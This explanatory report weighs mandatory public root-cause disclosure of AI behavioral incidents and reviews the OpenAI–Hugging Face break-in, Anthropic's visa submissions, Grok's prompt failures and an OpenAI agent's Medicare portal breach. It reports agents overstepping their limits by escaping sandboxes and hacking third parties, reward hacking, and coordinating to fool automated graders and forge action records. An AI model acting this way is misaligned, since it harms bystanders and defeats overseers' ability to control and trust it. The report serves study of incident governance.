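# Should AI Developers Have to Publicly Explain the Causes of Behavioral Incidents?

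## What it means to explain a model's misbehavior in public

When an AI model does something seriously wrong that nobody asked it to do, its developer can publish an account of the cause, give that account only to a public authority, or stay silent. Whether the law should require a public explanation became a pressing question in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI announced that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. The United States has no broad rule requiring developers to tell the public about dangerous model behavior before it causes concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). Developers published most of the existing explanations voluntarily.

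### Incidents, near misses and causes

A behavioral incident occurs when a model takes significant actions, or shows a pattern of conduct, that its developer did not intend. The term excludes outages and attacks on the model.

The nearest official definition is narrower. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies say a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the means by which humans oversee it. An action counts as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction, say in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI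 system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server causes both, while one that makes an unauthorized payment may cause only a control incident. A chatbot that begins flattering its users after an update may cross no security boundary, but this is still a behavioral incident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "near miss" in the sense common in safety science, to mean an event that could have caused harm but did not. The three agencies use the term for an event that could have become an incident but did not, and they count an agent's escape from its test environment as a full incident even if it harms nobody. Whether such an escape meets a reporting threshold can therefore depend on which definition the drafters used.

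The term "root cause" needs the most careful definition. A root cause is a condition without which the incident would probably not have happened, and whose removal should prevent a repeat. Many conditions meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, if a model breaks out of a test network because somebody left a connection open, the open connection was necessary for the break-out, but closing it prevents a repeat only if the model would not have tried another way out.

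### Four levels of disclosure, three audiences

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows how much admitting an incident differs from explaining it. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the State Department's working website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

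The least a developer could publish about such a case is a notice saying what happened, when, on what scale and to whom, such as "A model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department." A description of events adds the sequence, including the broken practice page and the model's search for a working one. The third level is the immediate technical cause, the feature of the set-up that let the event happen. In this case, that includes a test environment from which a model could reach a working government site. The deepest level is the cause in training or management. It would have to address why the model treated a broken page as an obstacle to get around instead of a reason to stop, and how the same thing could happen in August after it had happened in May.

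The last two levels lead to different repairs. Blocking the State Department's address fixes one test but does nothing about the next broken page on another site. A root-cause disclosure is a published account of the causes, the evidence for them and the fixes made. It has to reach at least the third level, and it fully qualifies only at the fourth. Existing disclosure duties often require much less. US securities rules on cybersecurity incidents, as Merken and Scarcella summarize them, cover an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, so a company can comply without giving a cause.

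Explanations differ in audience as well as depth. NIST, NSA and CISA treat coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as separate reporting practices. The owner of a hacked server needs to know quickly which machines the agent touched. A regulator can receive confidential details, ask for more, and compare one company's failures with another's. The public includes customers and journalists, along with outside researchers who could test the explanation and rival developers who could learn from it.

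A company can give each audience a different level of explanation. For example, it might send a regulator a full causal analysis in confidence and give the public two sentences. People who call for "transparency" often don't specify which level they want for which audience. Few people object to notifying victims promptly, and the main dispute is over whether the public should get the third and fourth levels.

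### What a good rule would achieve

Five measures matter in comparing one disclosure regime with another: timeliness, honesty, remediation, litigation cost and competitive cost.

Disclosure can be delayed both before and after a developer discovers an incident. In another case Hoefer recounts, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part. Faster disclosure also leaves less time to investigate. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of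 finishing its internal investigation first. Separate deadlines for giving notice and for explaining the cause would ease that conflict.

An honest account is accurate, leaves out nothing important, and states what the developer does not know. Even if every sentence is true, an account can mislead by stopping at the technical cause. This risk is the main reason for an independent investigation, which is led by people outside the developer on terms of access and publication that the developer does not control. Remediation covers whether the developer fixed the problem, whether the fix worked, and whether other developers could use the lesson.

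The two costs, litigation and competitive, fall first on the company. A candid report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value that as much as a safety researcher would. Some of the litigation cost, though, is compensation that injured people ought to receive, so a regime that eliminates this cost is not necessarily a good one. Competitive cost is the loss a firm suffers when rivals learn something useful from its disclosures, such as how it trains its models. Economists call this proprietary cost. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, the accounting theorist Dye defines information as proprietary, in general, if disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows.

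Much of the evidence on older disclosure laws comes from two types of study. A difference-in-differences study compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a rule with how it changed in places that did not. If fraud fell by 10 percent in states with a new law and by 7 percent elsewhere, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, assuming that fraud would have changed equally in both groups without the law. An event study measures how a firm's share price moves, relative to the market, in the days around an announcement. This movement reflects how much investors expect the news to cost the firm, which may differ greatly from the harm the incident caused others.

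### Why silence might take care of itself

There is a respectable argument that no law is necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, independently in the same year, showed that firms with private information may end up revealing all of it voluntarily. The firm with the best news discloses it. Buyers then infer that a silent firm does not have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too, and so on. This is commonly called the "unraveling" argument (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018).

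Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. The rest average 2.9, so an employer will treat any silent student as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among silent students drops to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have the same reason to reveal theirs. This repeats until it reaches the students at 2.0.

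Applied to AI, the argument is that a developer whose incident had an innocent cause will publish that cause, and customers will suspect developers that don't. That suspicion would push more developers to publish, until only the one with the most damning cause had anything to gain from silence. Customers could then infer from its silence that the cause was damning.

The result depends on four strong assumptions: the firm knows its own quality, outsiders know that it knows, the disclosure is verifiable, and disclosing costs nothing. If outsiders are unsure whether the firm knows its quality, or if disclosing is costly, the firm has reason to stay silent again.

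### When outsiders cannot tell whether the firm knows

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. In one of his two theories, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

Smith's notes give the model in a form that allows a worked example. Let p be the share of firms that do *not* know their own quality, μ the average quality of all firms, and F(t) the share of firms with quality below t. Firms that know their quality disclose it if it is above some threshold T and otherwise stay silent. A firm exactly at T must be indifferent between the two, which means that T equals the average quality of all the silent firms, ignorant and secretive together. That condition simplifies to:

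μ − T = ((1 − p) / p) × ∫ F(t) dt, with the integral running from the lowest quality up to T.

Now let quality run evenly from 0 to 100. The average is 50, F(t) is t/100, and the integral comes to T²/200, so that

50 − T = ((1 − p) / p) × T² / 200.

If half of the firms know their quality, p is 0.5 and the threshold T is about 41. Of 1,000 firms, 500 don't know their quality and average 50. Another 207 know they are below the threshold and average about 21. Together, these 707 silent firms average about 41, which confirms the threshold because a firm at that level would get the same value by disclosing its quality. If 90 percent of firms know their quality, the threshold falls to about 24.

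| Firms that know their quality | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

In these numbers, the firms that stay silent are always those with the worst news. For AI incidents, those are the explanations the public would most want. Silence also greatly benefits these firms. When half of firms are informed, a silent developer whose true score is 5 is treated as if it scored 41.

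Here, "quality" means how well the cause of an incident reflects on the developer. A freak accident would score near 100, and a known danger that managers ignored would score near 0. Because the causes of model behavior are often hard to establish, a developer can believably say it is still investigating, and outsiders have little means of checking. Smith suggests using Dye's framework in settings like this, where investors cannot tell whether managers hold verifiable information, and gives drug trials as an example.

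### When disclosure helps rivals

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops a different assumption, that disclosure is costless. Everyone knows that the firm is informed, but disclosure reduces the firm's value by a proprietary cost, c. As Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, managers therefore withhold whatever falls below a threshold, T. In the simplest version, with investors who are indifferent to risk, T − c equals the average quality of firms below T. On the scale from 0 to 100 that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 10 points, every firm below 20 withholds its information, and if the cost is 50, all firms do.

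Even when customers are sure that a developer knows what caused an incident, they can't tell why it stays silent. The cause may be shameful, or it may be tolerable but explaining it would show competitors how the developer trains its models.

This second model gives some support to a mandate. Smith notes that proprietary disclosure can benefit others, because rivals who learn from it gain part of what the firm loses. If a published root cause lets three competitors avoid the same failure, society may benefit overall even though the developer that disclosed it is worse off. The developer has no reason to count that benefit when it decides whether to publish.

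Neither model deserves too much weight, because both assume that managers care only about the short-term price and that whatever they disclose is true. Real managers release bad news more often than such models can explain, which Smith suggests may be because they worry about reputation, lawsuits and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unflattering accounts of their own agents. The assumption that disclosures are true is too optimistic, because a company can slant a root-cause account, which is much harder to verify than a grade average.

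### A duty to find out

If firms can safely stay silent about what they don't know, a law that makes them publish what they do know gives them a reason to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes this problem for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that investigates can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Under mandatory disclosure it has to publish both, so investigating is worth less to it and fewer firms do it. For a given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers learn more. But firms also learn less, so either regime can be better overall, depending on which effect is larger.

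If firms are liable only when they were careless, the same ambiguity remains. If they are liable for all harm, the two regimes become equivalent, since fully compensated consumers have no use for the information. This equivalence does not transfer well to AI incidents. The consumers in the model are deciding whether to buy a product, whereas Hugging Face was a bystander, and other developers want to know the cause of a failure so they can avoid repeating it.

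Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, compulsory disclosure would be desirable, because firms could no longer protect themselves by not gathering it. This point matters more for policy than their main theorem does. Regulators control information gathering only in part. For example, US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

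A duty to investigate may matter as much as a duty to publish. It could require developers to preserve logs, reconstruct what the agent did, and record by a fixed date what they had found and what they had failed to find. In Dye's model, raising the share of informed firms from half to 90 percent lowers the threshold below which they stay silent from 41 to 24, even without a publication rule, as long as outsiders know about the duty and believe that firms obey it. A duty to investigate would also make a publication rule easier to enforce, since the state cannot punish a company for withholding a cause unless it can show that the company knew it. The federal guidance already covers much of this, including evidence preservation, tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, but compliance is voluntary.

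### The case for a mandate and the case for leaving it voluntary

Supporters of a mandate can point to how the public learned of the recent incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that the information came from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. The voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Developers also had discretion over when to disclose. Fischer and Presta recount that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. There are also theoretical reasons to expect developers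 to disclose the worst causes last and to undervalue lessons that benefit others.

Defenders of voluntary practice can answer that the most useful accounts so far came from companies that were not under orders to publish. Requiring explanations while exposing companies to legal risk could replace those accounts with short statements drafted by lawyers to satisfy the rule, and could discourage the internal investigations that uncover causes. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. The two goals tend to require opposite designs, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. GovAI wants more compulsory reporting, but because of this problem it recommends trials of safe harbors, which are legal promises that a candid report will not count against the company that files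 it or will reduce its penalty.

Both sides want developers to find the causes of incidents and fix them. They disagree about how a company behaves once it knows its findings will become public, and about whether a well-designed duty to investigate can stop it from choosing not to look.

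## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next five weeks, it posted two updates, gave a conference talk, and released a technical report with a shorter summary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as the technical report. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the study with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI largely decided for itself what to publish and when, so the case is a good test of how fully a developer will voluntarily explain a serious incident.

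### From a note in May to an admission in July

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can attack a program through a known weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag." Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal OpenAI package service. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity filters.

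In its technical report, OpenAI traced the episode to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and going online without permission.

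On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service, and on July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know then that the message board existed.

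Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and soon had a new message board. On July 10, one of them found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Early on July 11, agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

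Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure led OpenAI to the truth. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence on July 20. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

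| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices the message board (about May 26) | OpenAI's public admission (July 21) | 56 |
| Alert about scanning (June 27) | First secrets taken from Hugging Face (July 11) | 14 |
| Alert about the package service (July 5) | First secrets taken (July 11) | 6 |
| First secrets taken (July 11) | Hugging Face's public notice (July 16) | 5 |
| First secrets taken (July 11) | Alert that exposed the agents (July 19) | 8 |
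| Alert that exposed the agents (July 19) | Public admission (July 21) | 2 |
| Public admission (July 21) | Talk at the Black Hat security conference (August 5) | 15 |
| Public admission (July 21) | Technical report and METR's study (August 26) | 36 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened on the day it found out, and told the public a day later. Nearly all of the delay came before that, so the effect of a disclosure deadline would have depended on when the deadline was counted from. OpenAI would have met almost any deadline counted from the day it linked its agents to the break-in. But a deadline counted from when an employee first saw an agent outside its permitted limits would have started running in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The federal guidance on incident response supports the earlier date, since it counts an escape from a test environment as a full incident.

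OpenAI also had little chance of hiding its involvement. Before the two companies compared findings on July 20, Hugging Face had discovered the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI's admission is therefore weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily disclose an incident that nobody else could trace to it. The details OpenAI gave afterward are better evidence, because Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs what happened in OpenAI's training runs.

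### The causes OpenAI named

The immediate technical cause was a series of previously unknown flaws in the package service, which let agents escape their sandboxes. In early July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its tests, but agents reached the internet by another route within about a day. A proper explanation therefore also had to cover why so many agents were looking for a way out.

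One reason was that many of them had tasks they could not complete. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but METR reports that the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way.

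Agents responded to impossible tasks by cheating, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this type of behavior became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

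OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get. Agents on the board adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary of the technical report, describes an agent that wrote it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

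Better monitoring might have caught this in time. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read the written reasoning, or "chain of thought," of many of its models, but it was not running them on these tests. It had also left out the instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain its products. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, it had used lessons from the incident to help them recognize this behavior, so they may not do as well on a different kind of incident.

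In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the models' conduct to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, long persistence, and messages from other agents. The combination may well have been rare, but the individual factors were not. OpenAI concedes in the same report that it can't ensure that every problem in its large training runs is solvable as intended. It deliberately trained the models to persist. It also found that during training, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and their unauthorized communication became more serious. The evidence in the report gives no reason to expect the problem to go away by itself, although the word "rare" would lead a reader to expect that.

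OpenAI's account gives the least detail about the decisions people made. OpenAI disclosed that staff saw the message board in late May and again on June 27, but it did not explain why they considered it harmless or why the leaders who approved the restart did not hear about it. It said that it was still reviewing those processes. The technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the summary published the same day admits a fault by saying that they "should have."

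### How the agents' motive changed

In its July 21 post, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to get test answers. It wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym." The explanation spread quickly. The following week, for instance, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that the models had hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers" to their test.

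METR and Redwood found that within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so most of them had no need to steal it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

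The evidence for this motive comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI classifier labeled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' past attempts for about 30 percent. When the classifier could assign several motives to one agent, it labeled 97 of the 100 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or past attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete but had some basis, since most agents apparently had both motives.

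The difference affects which fix a developer should choose. If agents are looking for answers, the developer can restrict access to them. If they are trying to deceive whatever grades them, the developer also has to consider that its records may be false. METR found that agents had faked the record of at least one action in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All the cases were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling automated checks rather than people. Still, a company that believed its agents were just looking for answers would have had less reason to check for forged records.

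OpenAI deserves credit for describing its July 21 findings as preliminary, but it stated the motive with much more confidence than two days of investigation could support, and its correction was incomplete. In its August summary, OpenAI acknowledged that most agents already had the flag and kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. But the technical report it published the same day still describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt at "finding or stealing the solution to a task."

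Other parts of the story changed too. On July 28, OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and that the model it had called "pre-release" was a prototype never intended for release. The message board and the origins in May became public at Black Hat on August 5. The public learned on August 26 that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May.

The facts least flattering to management thus came out last. This could mean that the investigation was slow or that the company was reluctant to disclose them. Outsiders can't easily tell which, as in Dye's model of firms that may or may not know the bad news. METR's experience supports the slow-investigation explanation to some extent. After its second visit to OpenAI, METR was working with transcripts that covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and it learned about the successful forgeries only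 on its third. If it had published after the planned two days, it would have missed one of its main findings. But this explanation fits the late May sighting less well, because OpenAI's own employees were the witnesses and the company didn't need to reconstruct thousands of transcripts to learn of it.

Partial disclosure was useful even before the full account came out. After the Black Hat talk, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that the behavior had begun while OpenAI was training a new model, and suggested that this was key to understanding what went wrong. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's report made training central to its explanation. An outsider could not have made that connection if OpenAI had only reported confidentially to a regulator.

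### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

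OpenAI limited the period they could study to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. That left out the training runs in May, where the behavior began, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behavior, although METR had included both topics in its own proposal for such inquiries, published on July 28, the day before it agreed on the scope with OpenAI.

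The outside study independently confirms OpenAI's account that agents coordinated on a message board, that impossible tasks drove many of them to it, and that they knew the attack was out of scope. It does not test OpenAI's claims about reward hacking in training, missed warnings, or what its monitors would have caught. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

The investigators also could not experiment on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that outsiders could not, for example, rerun the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still tried to escape. The investigators had to infer causes from transcripts.

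OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the study, apart from a high-level description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It cited intellectual property in both cases. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the cuts removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This is an example of proprietary cost, because the details of how the model was trained are both the most relevant to the root cause and the ones a rival would most like to have.

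The volume of material also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the three investigators could not have read everything in the time they had. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents sometimes made things up, and one left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but it could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

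In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they were aware their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and nothing suggests that they concealed a finding. Few investigators would have disclosed such a pressure at all. But any investigators would have a reason to be gentle when the developer can decide whether to allow the next inquiry. Because OpenAI controlled access and publication, the outside inquiry was not fully independent.

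Greater legal power would not necessarily have produced a better study. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they raised concerns about missing data, greatly increased the amount of analysis they could run, and lifted restrictions that had blocked their work. A company that expected a penalty might have handed over only what the law required. METR thanked OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" and called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR saw the cooperation first-hand, but it also had the incentive described in its own footnote.

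### How others received the explanations

Criticism began well before the reports. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date. On July 25, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency," according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense.

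The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected to the tone of the first announcement, telling Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. OpenAI's July 21 post gives his view some support, since it includes a chart comparing how well different models carry out long cyber operations and encourages security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's own models. A company can advertise a product's power by describing the damage it did, which gives developers a motive for disclosure that the economic models of silence leave out. That motive does not apply to failures that merely make a developer look careless.

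The August reports drew more specific complaints. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's 37 pages left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, any code, and the striking messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face had offered more technical proof about four weeks earlier, in a slightly shorter post-mortem with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

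Other sources partly fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's summary quotes many of the agents' messages and fragments of their reasoning, though the technical report has very few. METR says in general terms what the missing instructions were. Agents were to use only the intended weakness, and were warned that other approaches would fail. It is therefore unlikely that they simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do. The exact prompt would still be useful because ExploitGym's standard wording can be customized, and other developers who run the test would want to know whether OpenAI changed it.

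### The fixes, and who has checked them

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days after that shutdown, it also halted all training and use of the model itself. But on July 29, it found and stopped another version that was still running.

The most expensive step was to pause some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the pause covered only some aspects of training and that smaller runs continued. OpenAI's largest planned run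 was still on hold on August 26. The company gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. It is therefore unclear how much of the pause the incident alone would have caused.

Several of the lasting changes match the causes OpenAI named. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is also changing its training to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions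 from unauthorized sources.

OpenAI's statements do not make clear how much of this was in place by late August. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it "now" required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, but on August 26 it wrote that it was "implementing" them. Both statements can be true, because a company may adopt a rule before it fully complies with it. The technical report is similarly ambiguous. Under the heading "Changes made," it lists tools that OpenAI "is developing" and an escalation protocol described largely in the future tense. That protocol addresses the failure of late May and June, when staff who saw the agents communicating did not pass the news on.

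Outsiders had checked only part of the repair work. JFrog, which makes the software behind the package service, helped reproduce the flaws and confirm that the patches worked. The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired to assist its lawyers, validated key findings and helped identify improvements, though OpenAI describes that work only in general terms. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also reviewed the repair work, but the committee is part of the organization it oversees.

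The August publications contain no outside test of the new monitors, the stronger sandboxes or the retrained models. OpenAI's own figures are encouraging. In one set of experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. But OpenAI designed and ran those experiments and chose which results to publish. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* commented at the time that we would soon find out whether the improvements would prevent another such incident. Waiting for another incident is a poor way to test a repair, and OpenAI could have let METR examine the fixes while its investigators were already at the company.

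## How other AI incidents came to light

Other incidents from 2025 and 2026 came to light differently from the Hugging Face break-in. Some misbehavior was public from the start, while in other cases the developer knew about it for weeks before the victim did.

### Grok in 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said in a short post on X that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before replying. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them more strictly, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

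That statement gave an immediate technical cause but no deeper one. It did not name the person who made the change or explain how they got around the existing review. An xAI executive had already blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change in February, so an explanation of why the controls had failed twice would have been more useful.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI acknowledged the posts that day and said it was removing them. Musk first attributed the posts to Grok being too compliant with users. On July 12, xAI apologized and said a code update had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. These included instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experiment.

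This explanation was better than the one in May because it identified the text and when it was active. It still did not explain why the posts continued for most of a day despite the new monitoring. xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which is hard to accept in full. An instruction to be blunt would not make every chatbot praise Hitler, so the model's training probably contributed.

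### The Medicare portal

Nobody in Australia noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Early on June 19, Australian time, it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

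By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. In the meantime, the acting prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog's summary of the coverage.

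The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability," much as an outside researcher might report a bug, so a busy official could easily have missed that OpenAI's own model had exploited it.

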